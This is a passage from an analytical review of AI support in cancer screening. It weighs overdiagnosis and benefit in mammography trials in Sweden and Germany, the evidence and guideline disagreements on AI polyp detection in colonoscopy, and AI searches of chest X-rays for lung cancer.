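The result that did reach significance was sensitivity, which rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Nobody can count every cancer present on the day of a mammogram, so screening researchers use interval cancers as a stand-in for the missed ones:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity is 338 ÷ (338 + 82) for the AI group and 262 ÷ (262 + 93) for the control group. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and AI support had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen, to 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the improvement could therefore have come from overdiagnosis.

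The trial's other accuracy measures have the same weakness. The positive predictive value of a recall rose from 25.5% to 30.5%, but it would have risen just as much if the extra cancers were indolent. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, but it reflects false alarms rather than overdiagnoses.

Better reading also cannot prevent every interval cancer. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the tomosynthesis scans (mammograms taken in thin slices) of 46 women with interval cancers. In 41% of cases they could see no sign of cancer even in hindsight. An AI system had marked the right spot in 35%.

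Newer software may not help much with these cancers either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer version of one commercial system on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

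### What kinds of cancer the AI group gained

Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the extra cancers were worth finding. Their argument depends on how pathologists classify breast cancer. An invasive cancer has spread into surrounding tissue, while an in situ cancer is still confined to where it began, usually a milk duct. Grades run from I to III according to how abnormal the cells look. Invasive cancers also have molecular subtypes. Luminal A cancers respond to hormones, usually grow slowly and have the best outlook. The other subtypes, which include triple-negative cancer, are more likely to show up between screenings.

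Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and 21 of those were not luminal A. Another 12 were in situ cancers of the highest grade. In situ cancers of the lowest grade, which the researchers regarded as the clearest sign of overdiagnosis, did not increase.

This argument is reasonable, but it covers less than half of the extra cancers. High-grade in situ cancers and invasive subtypes other than luminal A make up 33 of the 76. The other 43 were mainly luminal A cancers (29) and intermediate-grade in situ cancers (9). The reassuring result for low-grade in situ cancer is based on three cases in each group. But among invasive cancers, the number of lowest-grade cases rose the most, from 67 to 100, accounting for 33 of the 53 extra.

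The table compares the cancers found at screening with interval cancers of the same type. Gommers and colleagues report 75 invasive interval cancers in the AI group, including 43 that were not luminal A, and 89 in the control group, including 59 that were not luminal A. The remaining figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| Type of cancer | At screening, AI group | At screening, control group | Interval, AI group | Interval, control group | Extra diagnoses with AI |
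|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, not luminal A | 98 | 77 | 43 | 59 | 5 |
| Invasive, luminal A or unclassified | 172 | 140 | 32 | 30 | 34 |
| In situ | 68 | 45 | 7 | 4 | 26 |
| All | 338 | 262 | 82 | 93 | 65 |

The results for the more aggressive subtypes are consistent with AI support leading to earlier diagnosis of dangerous cancers. Radiologists found 21 more at screening, and 16 fewer appeared over the next two years. Slower cancers and in situ cancers made up 60 of the 65 extra diagnoses, but there was no fall in interval cancers of these types.

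That doesn't prove the 60 were harmless. A slow cancer may take five or ten years to cause symptoms, so the results after two years of follow-up would look much the same whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed or caught very early. The counts are also small, and Gommers and colleagues present the subtype figures descriptively, not as a formal test. Still, the trial's best evidence of benefit comes from the aggressive cancers, which account for few of the extra diagnoses.

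In situ cancer also shows that sensitivity can reveal little about overdiagnosis. Radiologists in the AI group found about 50% more in situ cancers than those working without AI, yet sensitivity for these cancers was 90.7% with AI support and 91.8% without it, according to Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Few women notice an in situ cancer between screenings, so the number counted as missed stays close to zero however many the radiologists actually miss.

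### In situ cancer and the argument from grade

Most in situ cancers are ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells fill a milk duct without breaking out of it. Some become invasive, some never change, and a few disappear. DCIS makes up about a quarter of breast cancers in countries with screening programmes. Doctors treat it whenever they find it, so every overdiagnosis leads to unnecessary treatment, as *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* points out. Because treatment is routine, researchers seldom see what DCIS does when left alone. Surgery created the same problem for thyroid cancer in Korea. The first randomised trials of monitoring lower-grade DCIS instead of removing it will take years to give full results.

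In the meantime, researchers rely on simulations. In *Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition*, Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of 100,000 Dutch women. They ran each group twice, once with screening every two years from age 50 to 75 and once without screening. In the model, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) could regress, become invasive, or stay in the duct until the woman died of something else. About 20% of the DCIS cases diagnosed in the screened women were overdiagnoses.

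The model's overdiagnosis estimates by grade, which bear directly on the Swedish argument, were 24% for grade 1, 20% for grade 2 and 18% for grade 3. If the model is right, high-grade DCIS is only slightly less likely to be an overdiagnosis than low-grade DCIS, so the grade of the extra cases is weak evidence of how many needed finding. The result depends on uncertain assumptions, including that DCIS of every grade is equally likely to regress. An earlier model that Poelhekken and colleagues cite gave much higher estimates (60%, 56% and 45%), but the difference between grades was also fairly modest.

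Estimates of overdiagnosis depend far more on how it is defined than on the grade of the DCIS. Poelhekken and colleagues' estimates ranged from 18% to 94%, depending on what they counted. For example, a woman might have DCIS found at 60 that would otherwise have become an invasive cancer at 68. If researchers compare only the number of in situ cancers with and without screening, she looks overdiagnosed, because without screening her DCIS would never have been diagnosed. If they also count invasive cancers that began as DCIS, she has one diagnosis either way and no longer adds to the estimate. Leaving those invasive cancers out raised the estimate from 20% to 56%. The broader count is surely the right one here, since the purpose of finding DCIS is to catch it before it becomes invasive. At a rate of 20%, about 5 of the 23 extra in situ cancers in the Swedish trial would be overdiagnoses, although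 cancers that radiologists see only with AI's help may not be typical.

### A German study in which AI was the third reader

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested nearly the same version of Transpara in a different role, on 15,356 women at a German screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI score. If either found it suspicious, or if Transpara scored it 10, the case went to a consensus conference, where the radiologists could see the AI result and decided whether to recall the woman.

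The unit found 115 cancers, including 10 that the AI system detected and both radiologists missed. One of the ten was in situ, and the other nine were all invasive cancers of the slow-growing luminal-A-like type. That type made up 59 of the 99 invasive cancers in the study, so nine out of nine would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. The system missed 13 cancers that the radiologists detected, including four that were triple-negative.

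Finding the extra cancers added a much greater burden than it did in Sweden. The number of women recalled rose from 689 to 838, about 15 more for each of the 10 extra cancers. The radiologists also had 861 more cases to discuss at consensus conferences.

Lehnen and colleagues suggest that the shape of the tumours explains the pattern. Slow-growing cancers often cause the surrounding tissue to form scar-like strands, which distort the breast's structure on a mammogram. The software found 33 of the 36 invasive cancers that showed such distortion, compared with 24 for an average radiologist. Triple-negative cancers more often look like plain lumps, and on those the software did about as well as the average radiologist. An AI system may therefore be better at detecting slow-growing cancers because they look more distinctive on a mammogram, an effect separate from the length bias that affects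 all screening.

The researchers acknowledge that their results may raise concerns about overdiagnosis. But four of the nine luminal-A-like cancers were already more than 10 mm across, and some cancers of this type spread, often many years later. The study did not follow the women beyond the first screening, so it cannot show how many of the nine would have caused harm if left undetected.

### Why the Swedish and German results differ

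Part of the difference probably comes from when the radiologists saw the AI result. In Germany, an AI-only cancer is by definition one that two people had already missed, so it is likely to be faint or small. In Sweden, the AI score could also change a radiologist's mind about something visible. For example, a radiologist might take an obvious lump seriously on a mammogram with a score of 10 but otherwise dismiss it. This could explain why screening with AI support found more triple-negative cancers in Sweden (16 against 6), although neither study tested this directly.

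The designs also explain much of the difference in recalls. A third reader can only add cases to the conference. The Swedish radiologists could use a low score as a reason not to recall a woman, which may have offset the recalls that high scores added. The German radiologists already recalled 4.5% of women without AI, compared with 1.9% in Sweden, so they probably left fewer obvious cancers for the software to find.

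Chance may account for some of the rest, because the numbers are small. Four of the nine German cancers were lobular, a type that is often hard to see, and the software flagged 13 of the 14 purely lobular cancers in the study. In Sweden, radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI support and 40 without it. There is no obvious reason why the same software would help detect lobular cancer in one country and hinder it in the other, and the Swedish difference could easily be due to chance.

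The Swedish trial deserves more weight than the German study because it is larger, randomised and has two years of follow-up. However, the German study can identify the individual cancers that the software added, which the trial can't. The 76 extra cancers in Sweden are a difference between two groups of women, so nobody can say which of the 338 they were.

### The larger German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a much larger German study of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites. PRAIM used a different system, made by Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers. The system tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net", which alerted radiologists only after they had judged a mammogram normal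 that the system rated highly suspicious. Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 61 of them DCIS.

With AI support, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalls were slightly lower. More than half of the increase was DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Detection of the lowest-grade invasive cancers was 30% higher with AI support, and detection of the highest-grade ones was 29% lower. At first glance, these results suggest overdiagnosis more than the Swedish results do.

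| | Swedish trial (MASAI) | German third-reader study | Larger German study (PRAIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 15,356 | 461,818 |
| Extra cancers per 1,000 women | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Extra in situ cancers per 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Change in recalls per 1,000 | +1.5 | +9.7 | −1.0 |

But PRAIM was not randomised, and the radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for mammograms the AI had tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so women with cancer tended to end up in the control group. To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely each mammogram was to have an AI-supported reading, given who read it and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. They then gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI support. In simulations this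 method removed the bias.

The fall in high-grade cancers is a reason to doubt that the correction removed all of the bias. An alert that only prompts radiologists to look again is unlikely to make them miss aggressive cancers. The "normal" tags might have made them less careful, but they found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group, and there were few others to miss. A likelier explanation is that radiologists still tended to read the most suspicious mammograms in their usual software, since the correction recorded only whether a mammogram had a "normal" tag and not how suspicious it looked. If so, the mix of grades is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The rise in DCIS is harder to dismiss, because the Swedish trial also found one, though it was smaller. Eisemann and colleagues say that judging overdiagnosis will take two to three years of follow-up.

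### How much overdiagnosis mammography already causes

Any overdiagnosis from AI adds to what screening already causes. Wang and colleagues report that published estimates of this existing overdiagnosis range from about 10% to more than 50% of screen-detected cancers, depending on the study design. An independent UK panel, cited by Bertolaccini and colleagues, put the figure at 11–19% and estimated that screening reduces breast cancer deaths by about 20%. Differences in the length of follow-up explain part of the variation, as they did in the lung cancer trials.

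Bertolaccini and colleagues also quote a summary of outcomes for 1,000 screened women. Screening saves 8 of them from dying of breast cancer and overdiagnoses 4. Another 200 have further tests for something benign, including 30 who have a biopsy. These figures are fairly favourable to screening, and a higher estimate of overdiagnosis would change the balance considerably.

If these estimates of 11–19% apply to the Swedish trial, about 30 to 50 of the 262 cancers in the control group were overdiagnoses. If the same share of the 76 extra cancers were harmless, AI support would have added 8 to 14 overdiagnoses. If all 65 unexplained diagnoses were harmless, AI support would have more than doubled the number. The real figure is probably in between. Cancers that are hard to see are more likely than average to be small and slow-growing, but some like them will certainly be diagnosed in the control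 group eventually.

The European panel is more confident. Bertolaccini and colleagues write that most of the extra Swedish cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, "suggesting a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis." That description fits dangerous cancers caught early and indolent invasive cancers equally well, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The 16 fewer aggressive interval cancers would have been a better argument. The panel also reports that Italian guidelines now suggest using AI to decide which mammograms need two readers. That recommendation is easier to defend because it requires only that AI support saves work without missing more cancers.

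### What later screening rounds and newer trials can add

Kristina Lång, who leads the Swedish trial, told Allegretto that her team plans to study the next screening round and the long-term rate of advanced cancer. If AI support mostly brought diagnoses forward, the control group should have more cancers at the next round, and the gap of 65 should shrink.

A shrinking gap would not rule out overdiagnosis, however. A harmless cancer that radiologists missed in 2022 may have grown enough for them to see it in 2024. A woman in the control group with such a cancer would then be overdiagnosed too, two years later, and the gap would shrink. It would shrink even faster if the clinics began using AI for everyone. A fall in advanced cancers in the AI group would be much stronger evidence of benefit, because finding harmless cancers can't prevent advanced ones. The researchers will also need to follow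 older women long enough. Overdiagnosis is more common among them, but short follow-up hides it, according to *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis*.

AI can also be used to choose which women should have a better test. In ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish randomised trial published in November 2026, an AI system examined mammograms that radiologists had already cleared and picked out 1,315 women at high risk of breast cancer. The researchers compared women who had an additional MRI with women who did not. They counted what they called early detection failures, meaning interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports 4.8 failures per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it over 27 months.

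If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 3 women against 17, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But this outcome is a better measure than the number of cancers found, because detecting a small, harmless cancer with MRI does not improve it. The trial also shows the value of a high base rate, since the AI system had found a group in which many more women had a dangerous cancer that could be missed. Interval cancers alone fell by 19.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 4.1 per 1,000 in an earlier Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. MRI causes many false alarms and can also overdiagnose, so a screening programme would need to weigh those harms before offering it.

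The largest trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), has only just begun. England launched it on 23 November 2026 with £10 million of funding and plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported that recruitment had started by early December. If half of the women have AI-supported reading and interval cancers are about as common as in Sweden, a trial of that size would be just large enough to distinguish a 12% fall in interval cancers from chance.

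## AI polyp detection in colonoscopy and three guideline panels

Colonoscopy can prevent cancers as well as find them, whereas mammography mostly finds cancers that already exist. The doctor passes a thin, flexible camera through the large bowel, looks for polyps (small growths on the lining) and removes them during the same examination. Most colorectal cancers start as polyps, so removing the right ones prevents some cancers. More than 40 randomised trials have tested AI software that helps doctors spot polyps. In 2025 three guideline panels reviewed much the same evidence and reached different conclusions. One advised against routine use, one made no recommendation, and one made a weak recommendation in favour.

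### How the software marks polyps

Developers train the software on large collections of colonoscopy images and video in which people have marked the polyps, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, a 2026 review. During the examination, the software draws a coloured box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp, and some systems also make a sound. The doctor looks again and decides whether to remove the growth. A false alarm, such as a box around a fold in the bowel wall, usually delays the examination by a few seconds.

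The most important polyps are adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), guidance for the health service in England, also highlights sessile serrated lesions, which can become cancer and are harder to see. Many other polyps are harmless, and removing one is in effect acting on a false alarm. Removing an adenoma that would never have become cancer is overdiagnosis.

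### Why doctors count adenomas

A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of screening colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Differentiation of Colon Polyps*, a 2019 review, reports that rates range from 7% to 53% between doctors and that 20–30% of adenomas may be missed. Patients of doctors with low rates are more likely to develop cancer after a colonoscopy that seemed to clear them. Each extra percentage point is associated with a 3% lower risk of such cancers, according to research that Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) cite in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*. Professional societies now expect a rate of at least 35%. The rate is also a convenient measure because a clinic can calculate it within months.

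However, a patient with one 3 mm adenoma raises the rate as much as a patient with a 20 mm one. The rate's link with cancer also comes from comparing doctors, and a doctor with a high rate is probably careful in other ways too, such as cleaning the bowel wall, inspecting behind folds and removing polyps completely. Software that raises the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas may not bring those other benefits.

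Polyps of 5 mm or less are called diminutive, and very few of them ever become cancer. Doctors find adenomas in more than a third of the people they examine, but only a few per cent of people ever get colorectal cancer, so most adenomas must be harmless. Researchers build this into their simulations of the disease. *Advancing the Evaluation of Risk-Stratified Colorectal Cancer Screening* describes a model in which adenomas may grow from small to medium to large, and only some can turn into cancer. Growth is slow, so many patients die of something else before a tiny adenoma could become dangerous. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that doctors must remove more than 2,000 diminutive polyps to prevent one case of cancer.

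### What the trials found

The European panel's statement, *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), summarises 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 percentage points. They found an advanced lesion, the kind most likely to become cancer, in 12.7% with AI and 11.5% without it, a gain of 1.2 points. The American panel estimated the gain in advanced lesions at about 2 points, with a range from 0 to 4.

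AI helped doctors find about 22 more adenomas per 100 colonoscopies, but only about one of these was advanced. The estimate for advanced adenomas ranged from one fewer to two more. Doctors also found a harmless type of polyp in 34.0% of patients when they used AI and in 28.8% when they did not.

None of these trials measured whether fewer people developed cancer. The strongest evidence that the software finds adenomas that doctors miss comes from six small trials in which patients had two colonoscopies in a row. Doctors missed 35% of adenomas without AI and 16% with it. The software therefore helps doctors find more adenomas, as intended, but it is still unclear how much patients benefit from finding the extra ones.

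### How the microsimulation reached its figures

To answer that question, Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, built a microsimulation, a computer model that follows a large number of invented patients one by one. They simulated groups of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69 for ten years, with and without AI. The calculation has roughly four steps:

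1. Each simulated person has a colonoscopy by a doctor with a certain adenoma detection rate.
2. AI raises that rate by the amount seen in the trials.
3. The person's risk of cancer falls to the risk that an observational study found among patients of doctors with higher rates.
4. The model counts cancers, deaths, complications and the people who need surveillance, meaning further colonoscopies at set intervals because of what the doctor found.

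The table gives the results for people who go straight to colonoscopy, as Bretthauer and colleagues report them.

| Per 10,000 people over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Cancers appearing after the colonoscopy | 34 | 23 | 11 fewer (22 fewer to 12 more) |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
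| People needing surveillance | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |
| Serious bleeding | 19 | 20 | 1 more (9 fewer to 11 more) |

For one patient, the software has about a 1 in 900 chance of preventing cancer in the next ten years and a 1 in 16 chance of leading to surveillance the patient would not otherwise have needed. Each surveillance colonoscopy means a day or more of strong laxatives, often sedation, some anxiety and a small risk of bleeding or a torn bowel. It also takes an appointment that a clinic could have given to somebody with symptoms. Extra surveillance is a much milder harm than an unnecessary thyroid operation, but it affects far more people than the benefit does.

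The estimate depends mostly on the third step, which assumes that a detection rate raised by software protects patients as well as the same rate achieved by a doctor working alone. Twenty-two extra adenomas per 100 colonoscopies is 2,200 per 10,000, including about 100 advanced ones. If removing 2,000 tiny polyps prevents one cancer, then by a rough calculation the non-advanced adenomas would account for only one or two of the 11 cancers, and removing the advanced ones would have to prevent the rest. That is plausible, since advanced adenomas are far more dangerous, but the trials have not established that AI finds more of them.

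Hassan and colleagues report that the results are sensitive to how much screening itself lowers cancer risk and how much AI raises the detection rate. The ten-year time frame also matters, because it is short for a tiny adenoma to grow into cancer, and the model may leave out cancers that AI would prevent later. Thiruvengadam and colleagues (2023) followed simulated Americans until death or age 100, with repeated colonoscopies from the age of 45. They estimated 79 fewer cancers and 34 fewer deaths per 10,000 people, according to the review *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*. An earlier model, in *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence for screening colonoscopy*, predicted that AI would prevent 7,194 cancers and 2,089 deaths a year in the United States while saving $290 million. A lifetime is the fairer time frame for a slow disease, but it also allows more years for a wrong assumption about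 tiny adenomas to inflate the benefit.

The best-known figures (11, 2 and 635) are for people who go straight to colonoscopy. In many European countries, people first take a stool test for hidden blood, and only those with a positive result have a colonoscopy. For this group, Hassan and colleagues estimated that AI would lead to about 5 fewer cancers per 10,000 people and only 82 more people under surveillance. AI added fewer people because more than half of the group needed surveillance even without it. Taken at face value, that is 16 extra people under surveillance for each cancer prevented, compared with 58 when everybody goes straight to colonoscopy. The range for the cancer estimate again includes zero, but the surveillance burden is clearly lighter where adenomas are common.

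### Where the three panels parted

*Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) is a guideline from a panel convened with *The BMJ*. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) published its own, *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan and colleagues, 2025). Bretthauer and colleagues wrote for the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE).

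| | BMJ panel | AGA | ESGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Weak recommendation against routine use | No recommendation | Weak recommendation for use |
| Cost | Left for a later update | Counted | Absent from both voting options |
| Who decided | 11 healthcare providers, 7 methodologists, 3 patients | Clinical experts and methodologists | 19 voting members of the society, 13 of them in favour |

All three panels relied on the same microsimulation and on closely overlapping reviews of the trials. Shahnaz Sultan, who led the American guideline, is also an author of the BMJ guideline and of the microsimulation. Michael Bretthauer is an author of the microsimulation and the European statement.

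All three panels rated the certainty of the evidence on cancers and deaths as low or very low. Sultan told GI & Hepatology News, in an article that The Hospitalist (2025) also carried, that the modelling "included a lot of assumptions", which lowered the American panel's confidence. The panels differed over what to do when a benefit is small and doubtful and a burden is nearly certain. The BMJ panel saw that combination as a reason not to use the software routinely, while the European majority gave more weight to the possibility of avoiding a cancer. Larry Kim, the AGA's president-elect, who did not work on the guideline, said in the same article that "when evidence for benefit is uncertain, underlying values are critical."

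The voting procedure probably mattered too. The European members could vote for a weak recommendation either for or against the software, but they could not vote to make no recommendation, which is what the Americans decided. Some of the 13 might have chosen that option, and four switched votes would have reversed the result. The European panel also limited its question to screening and surveillance, whereas the BMJ panel included people with symptoms.

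Both the BMJ and European panels based their decisions on what well-informed patients would want, but they reached opposite conclusions. Foroutan and colleagues found that patients value a lower risk of death and good care but worry about anxiety, overdiagnosis and more frequent colonoscopies. Bretthauer and colleagues add that the BMJ panel found no relevant study of patients' preferences about this software, so both panels had to guess. Three patients took part in the BMJ decision, while the European panel consisted of experts in colonoscopy. Researchers could cheaply learn much of what patients want by showing people the figures in the table and asking whether they would choose to have the software used.

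Competing interests don't explain the split well. *The BMJ* and its partner organisation judged that nobody on their panel had a relevant competing interest. Cesare Hassan, who sat on the American panel and also worked on the microsimulation, was a consultant for Fujifilm and Olympus. Both companies sell polyp-detection software, yet the panel did not endorse it. The European society let three members join its panel but barred them from voting because of industry ties. Its statement lists links to endoscopy companies for four members, so at least one of the four kept a vote, perhaps because the society did not consider the link relevant to AI. Professional background may have had more influence, since people who specialise in finding polyps may put a high value on finding more of them.

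For people who go straight to colonoscopy, the BMJ panel has the better argument. The model's range for extra surveillance is narrow and well above zero, while its range for the change in cancers includes an increase. For people who have had a positive stool test, the arguments are much more evenly balanced, because AI adds little surveillance. The European society made a single recommendation for both groups, and separate ones might have been better.

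NICE took another approach in March 2026. It allowed hospitals in England to use six detection systems for four years, provided that the companies collect evidence on the size and type of adenomas found and on cancers after colonoscopy. This is a sensible response to uncertainty if the companies gather the data. Without a comparison group, though, even good records of later cancers may not show whether the software prevented any.

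### Two trials from 2026

Hsu and colleagues tested the software at four Taiwanese hospitals whose doctors already had high detection rates. They analysed 1,356 people, nearly two-thirds of whom had a positive stool test. Doctors found adenomas in 58.5% of patients with AI and 53.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an exploratory analysis of people with a positive stool test, the rates were 65.3% with AI and 57.4% without it. The increase was in tiny adenomas, with no significant increase in those of 6 mm or more. The average number of advanced adenomas barely differed (0.26 per patient with AI and 0.24 without it).

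The researchers then worked out when each patient would need to come back. Under American guidelines, 10.4% of the AI group would return after three to five years, compared with 7.2% of the control group. Among people with a positive stool test, the figures were 13.2% and 7.3%. But under European guidelines, which have a single intensive interval of three years, the figures were almost the same (18.4% and 17.9%).

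Under the American guidelines, three or four small adenomas are enough to bring a patient back within five years, so finding a few extra tiny ones can move someone into that group, whereas under the European guidelines a patient with four small adenomas normally returns to routine screening. Much of the harm from surveillance therefore depends on the guideline rather than the software.

This also casts some doubt on the figure of 635. Trials found about 800 more people with an adenoma per 10,000, so in the model, about four-fifths of them apparently enter surveillance at some point in ten years. In Taiwan, fewer than a third of the patients with an adenoma would have needed the three-year European interval. The two measures differ, but countries that follow the European rules strictly may see a smaller burden than the panels assumed.

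Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, ran a trial with 914 patients at five German practices. Most patients came for screening or surveillance, and all the doctors had more than ten years of experience. The doctors found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with AI and 32.9% without it, a difference that was not significant. The total number of adenomas was also similar (261 with AI and 264 without), but 74% of those in the AI group were under 6 mm, compared with 61% in the other group. Doctors found 29 advanced adenomas with AI and 41 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

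The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from the software. It was big enough to detect a gain of about 9 points, and Lux and colleagues calculate that confirming a gain as small as theirs would take more than 6,000 patients per group. The confidence interval, from 4.5 points lower to 7.7 points higher, is compatible with the Taiwanese result but just excludes the pooled gain of 8 points. The software was also the researchers' own, although it had performed about as well as commercial products on a shared set of test data.

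Lux and colleagues also cite a recent meta-analysis that found a gain of less than one point. They suspect that some trials exaggerate the benefit, because most took place in academic hospitals and doctors know when they are using the software. In one study they cite, detection rates rose simply because doctors knew someone was timing them. If the gain in ordinary practice is only a point or two, both the cancers prevented and the extra surveillance would be well below the modelled figures.

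### Software that classifies polyps

One proposed remedy is a second kind of AI that estimates during the colonoscopy whether a polyp is an adenoma. If the software is reliable, doctors could leave harmless tiny polyps in place, or remove tiny polyps and discard them without paying a pathologist to examine them. Leaving polyps in place is an option only in the rectum and the neighbouring part of the bowel, where harmless polyps are common. For this use, the European society requires a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, while American endoscopists require that at least 90% of the polyps judged harmless really are.

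Lagström and colleagues tested GI Genius, a widely studied system, at four Danish centres. The software classified 184 tiny polyps in this part of the bowel. It correctly identified 107 of the 115 adenomas (93% sensitivity) but only 23 of the 69 other polyps (33% specificity). A doctor who followed it would have left 31 polyps in place, 8 of which were adenomas. Its non-adenoma classifications were therefore correct only 74% of the time, well below the American standard. It failed to classify another 33 tiny polyps, which the doctor would have had to remove.

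An earlier study of the same system reported a specificity of 93.2% and a sensitivity of 82%, and 97.6% of the polyps classified as harmless were not adenomas. Part of the contrast arises because adenomas were less common in the earlier study. By Bayes' rule, those three figures imply that only about 11% of its polyps were adenomas, compared with 63% in Denmark. Even with the earlier study's better specificity, only about 76% of the Danish polyps classified as harmless would not have been adenomas. A hospital therefore can't assume that a system that met the American standard elsewhere will meet it locally.

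The base rate does not explain why specificity was so low. Lagström and colleagues suggest that pathologists may sometimes mistake a fragment of a tiny adenoma for normal tissue, which would make a correct classification look wrong, but they doubt that this accounts for the whole difference. In *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) considered the studies of classification software too varied to combine into one estimate.

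In practice, a doctor would use the software as advice. Oleksiw, Medawar and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-assisted versus unassisted optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps*, studied 1,827 tiny polyps in Montreal. Doctors recognised 85.6% of adenomas with the software and 83.8% without it, which was not a significant difference. They could choose whether to use it, so this comparison is less reliable than one from a randomised trial. The software alone recognised 76.1%. NICE restricts software that classifies polyps to research, and *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* says such software is not yet ready to decide whether a polyp needs removing.

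Better accuracy would solve only part of the problem. A perfect classifier would spare patients the removal of harmless polyps, but it would still correctly label every 3 mm adenoma, which the doctor would remove and count when setting the date of the next colonoscopy. Since adenomas cause most of the extra surveillance, the figure of 635 people would hardly change. Reducing it would take software that can identify which adenomas are likely to grow, or surveillance rules that ignore a few tiny ones. The rules are much easier to change because developers, as with thyroid cancer, lack data on which growths would have progressed, since doctors remove nearly every adenoma they find.

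## AI search for lung cancer on routine chest X-rays and CT scans

Hospitals take chest X-rays for broken ribs, coughs and many other reasons, and AI software can search all of them for lung cancer. A shadow on the lung may take years of scans to explain. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes a study of such searches at 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the software analysed 494,688 X-rays, and doctors later diagnosed 209 previously unknown lung malignancies. Daniel Kvak, who presented the results, is chief technology officer of Carebot, a Prague company that develops AI for radiology.

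### From 494,688 X-rays to 209 cancers

The software flagged possible abnormalities. Radiologists then reviewed the images, and an outside panel reviewed the flagged ones again. They selected 4,288 X-rays (0.9%) for follow-up. The patients had a CT scan within 29 days, and some then had a PET scan, a biopsy or a bronchoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the airways.

The yield was one cancer per 2,367 X-rays and one per 21 selected for follow-up. If each selected patient had one CT scan, doctors scanned about 20 people without cancer for every person who had it. The positive predictive value of the software's flags must be lower than the 4.9% for selected X-rays, because the radiologists had already dismissed some flags.

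The study had no control group, so nobody can say how many of the 209 cancers were found only because of the software. Radiologists read chest X-rays anyway and would have noticed some of these tumours, and others would soon have caused symptoms. Only a randomised comparison could measure how many extra cancers the software finds.

As evidence of earlier diagnosis, Kvak reports that 44.1% of patients with newly diagnosed lung cancer had stage I to III disease, compared with 29.3% of patients whose cancer was already known or had been treated. This comparison is poor because a successfully removed tumour no longer shows on an X-ray, so treated patients who still show cancer are mostly those in whom it came back or spread.

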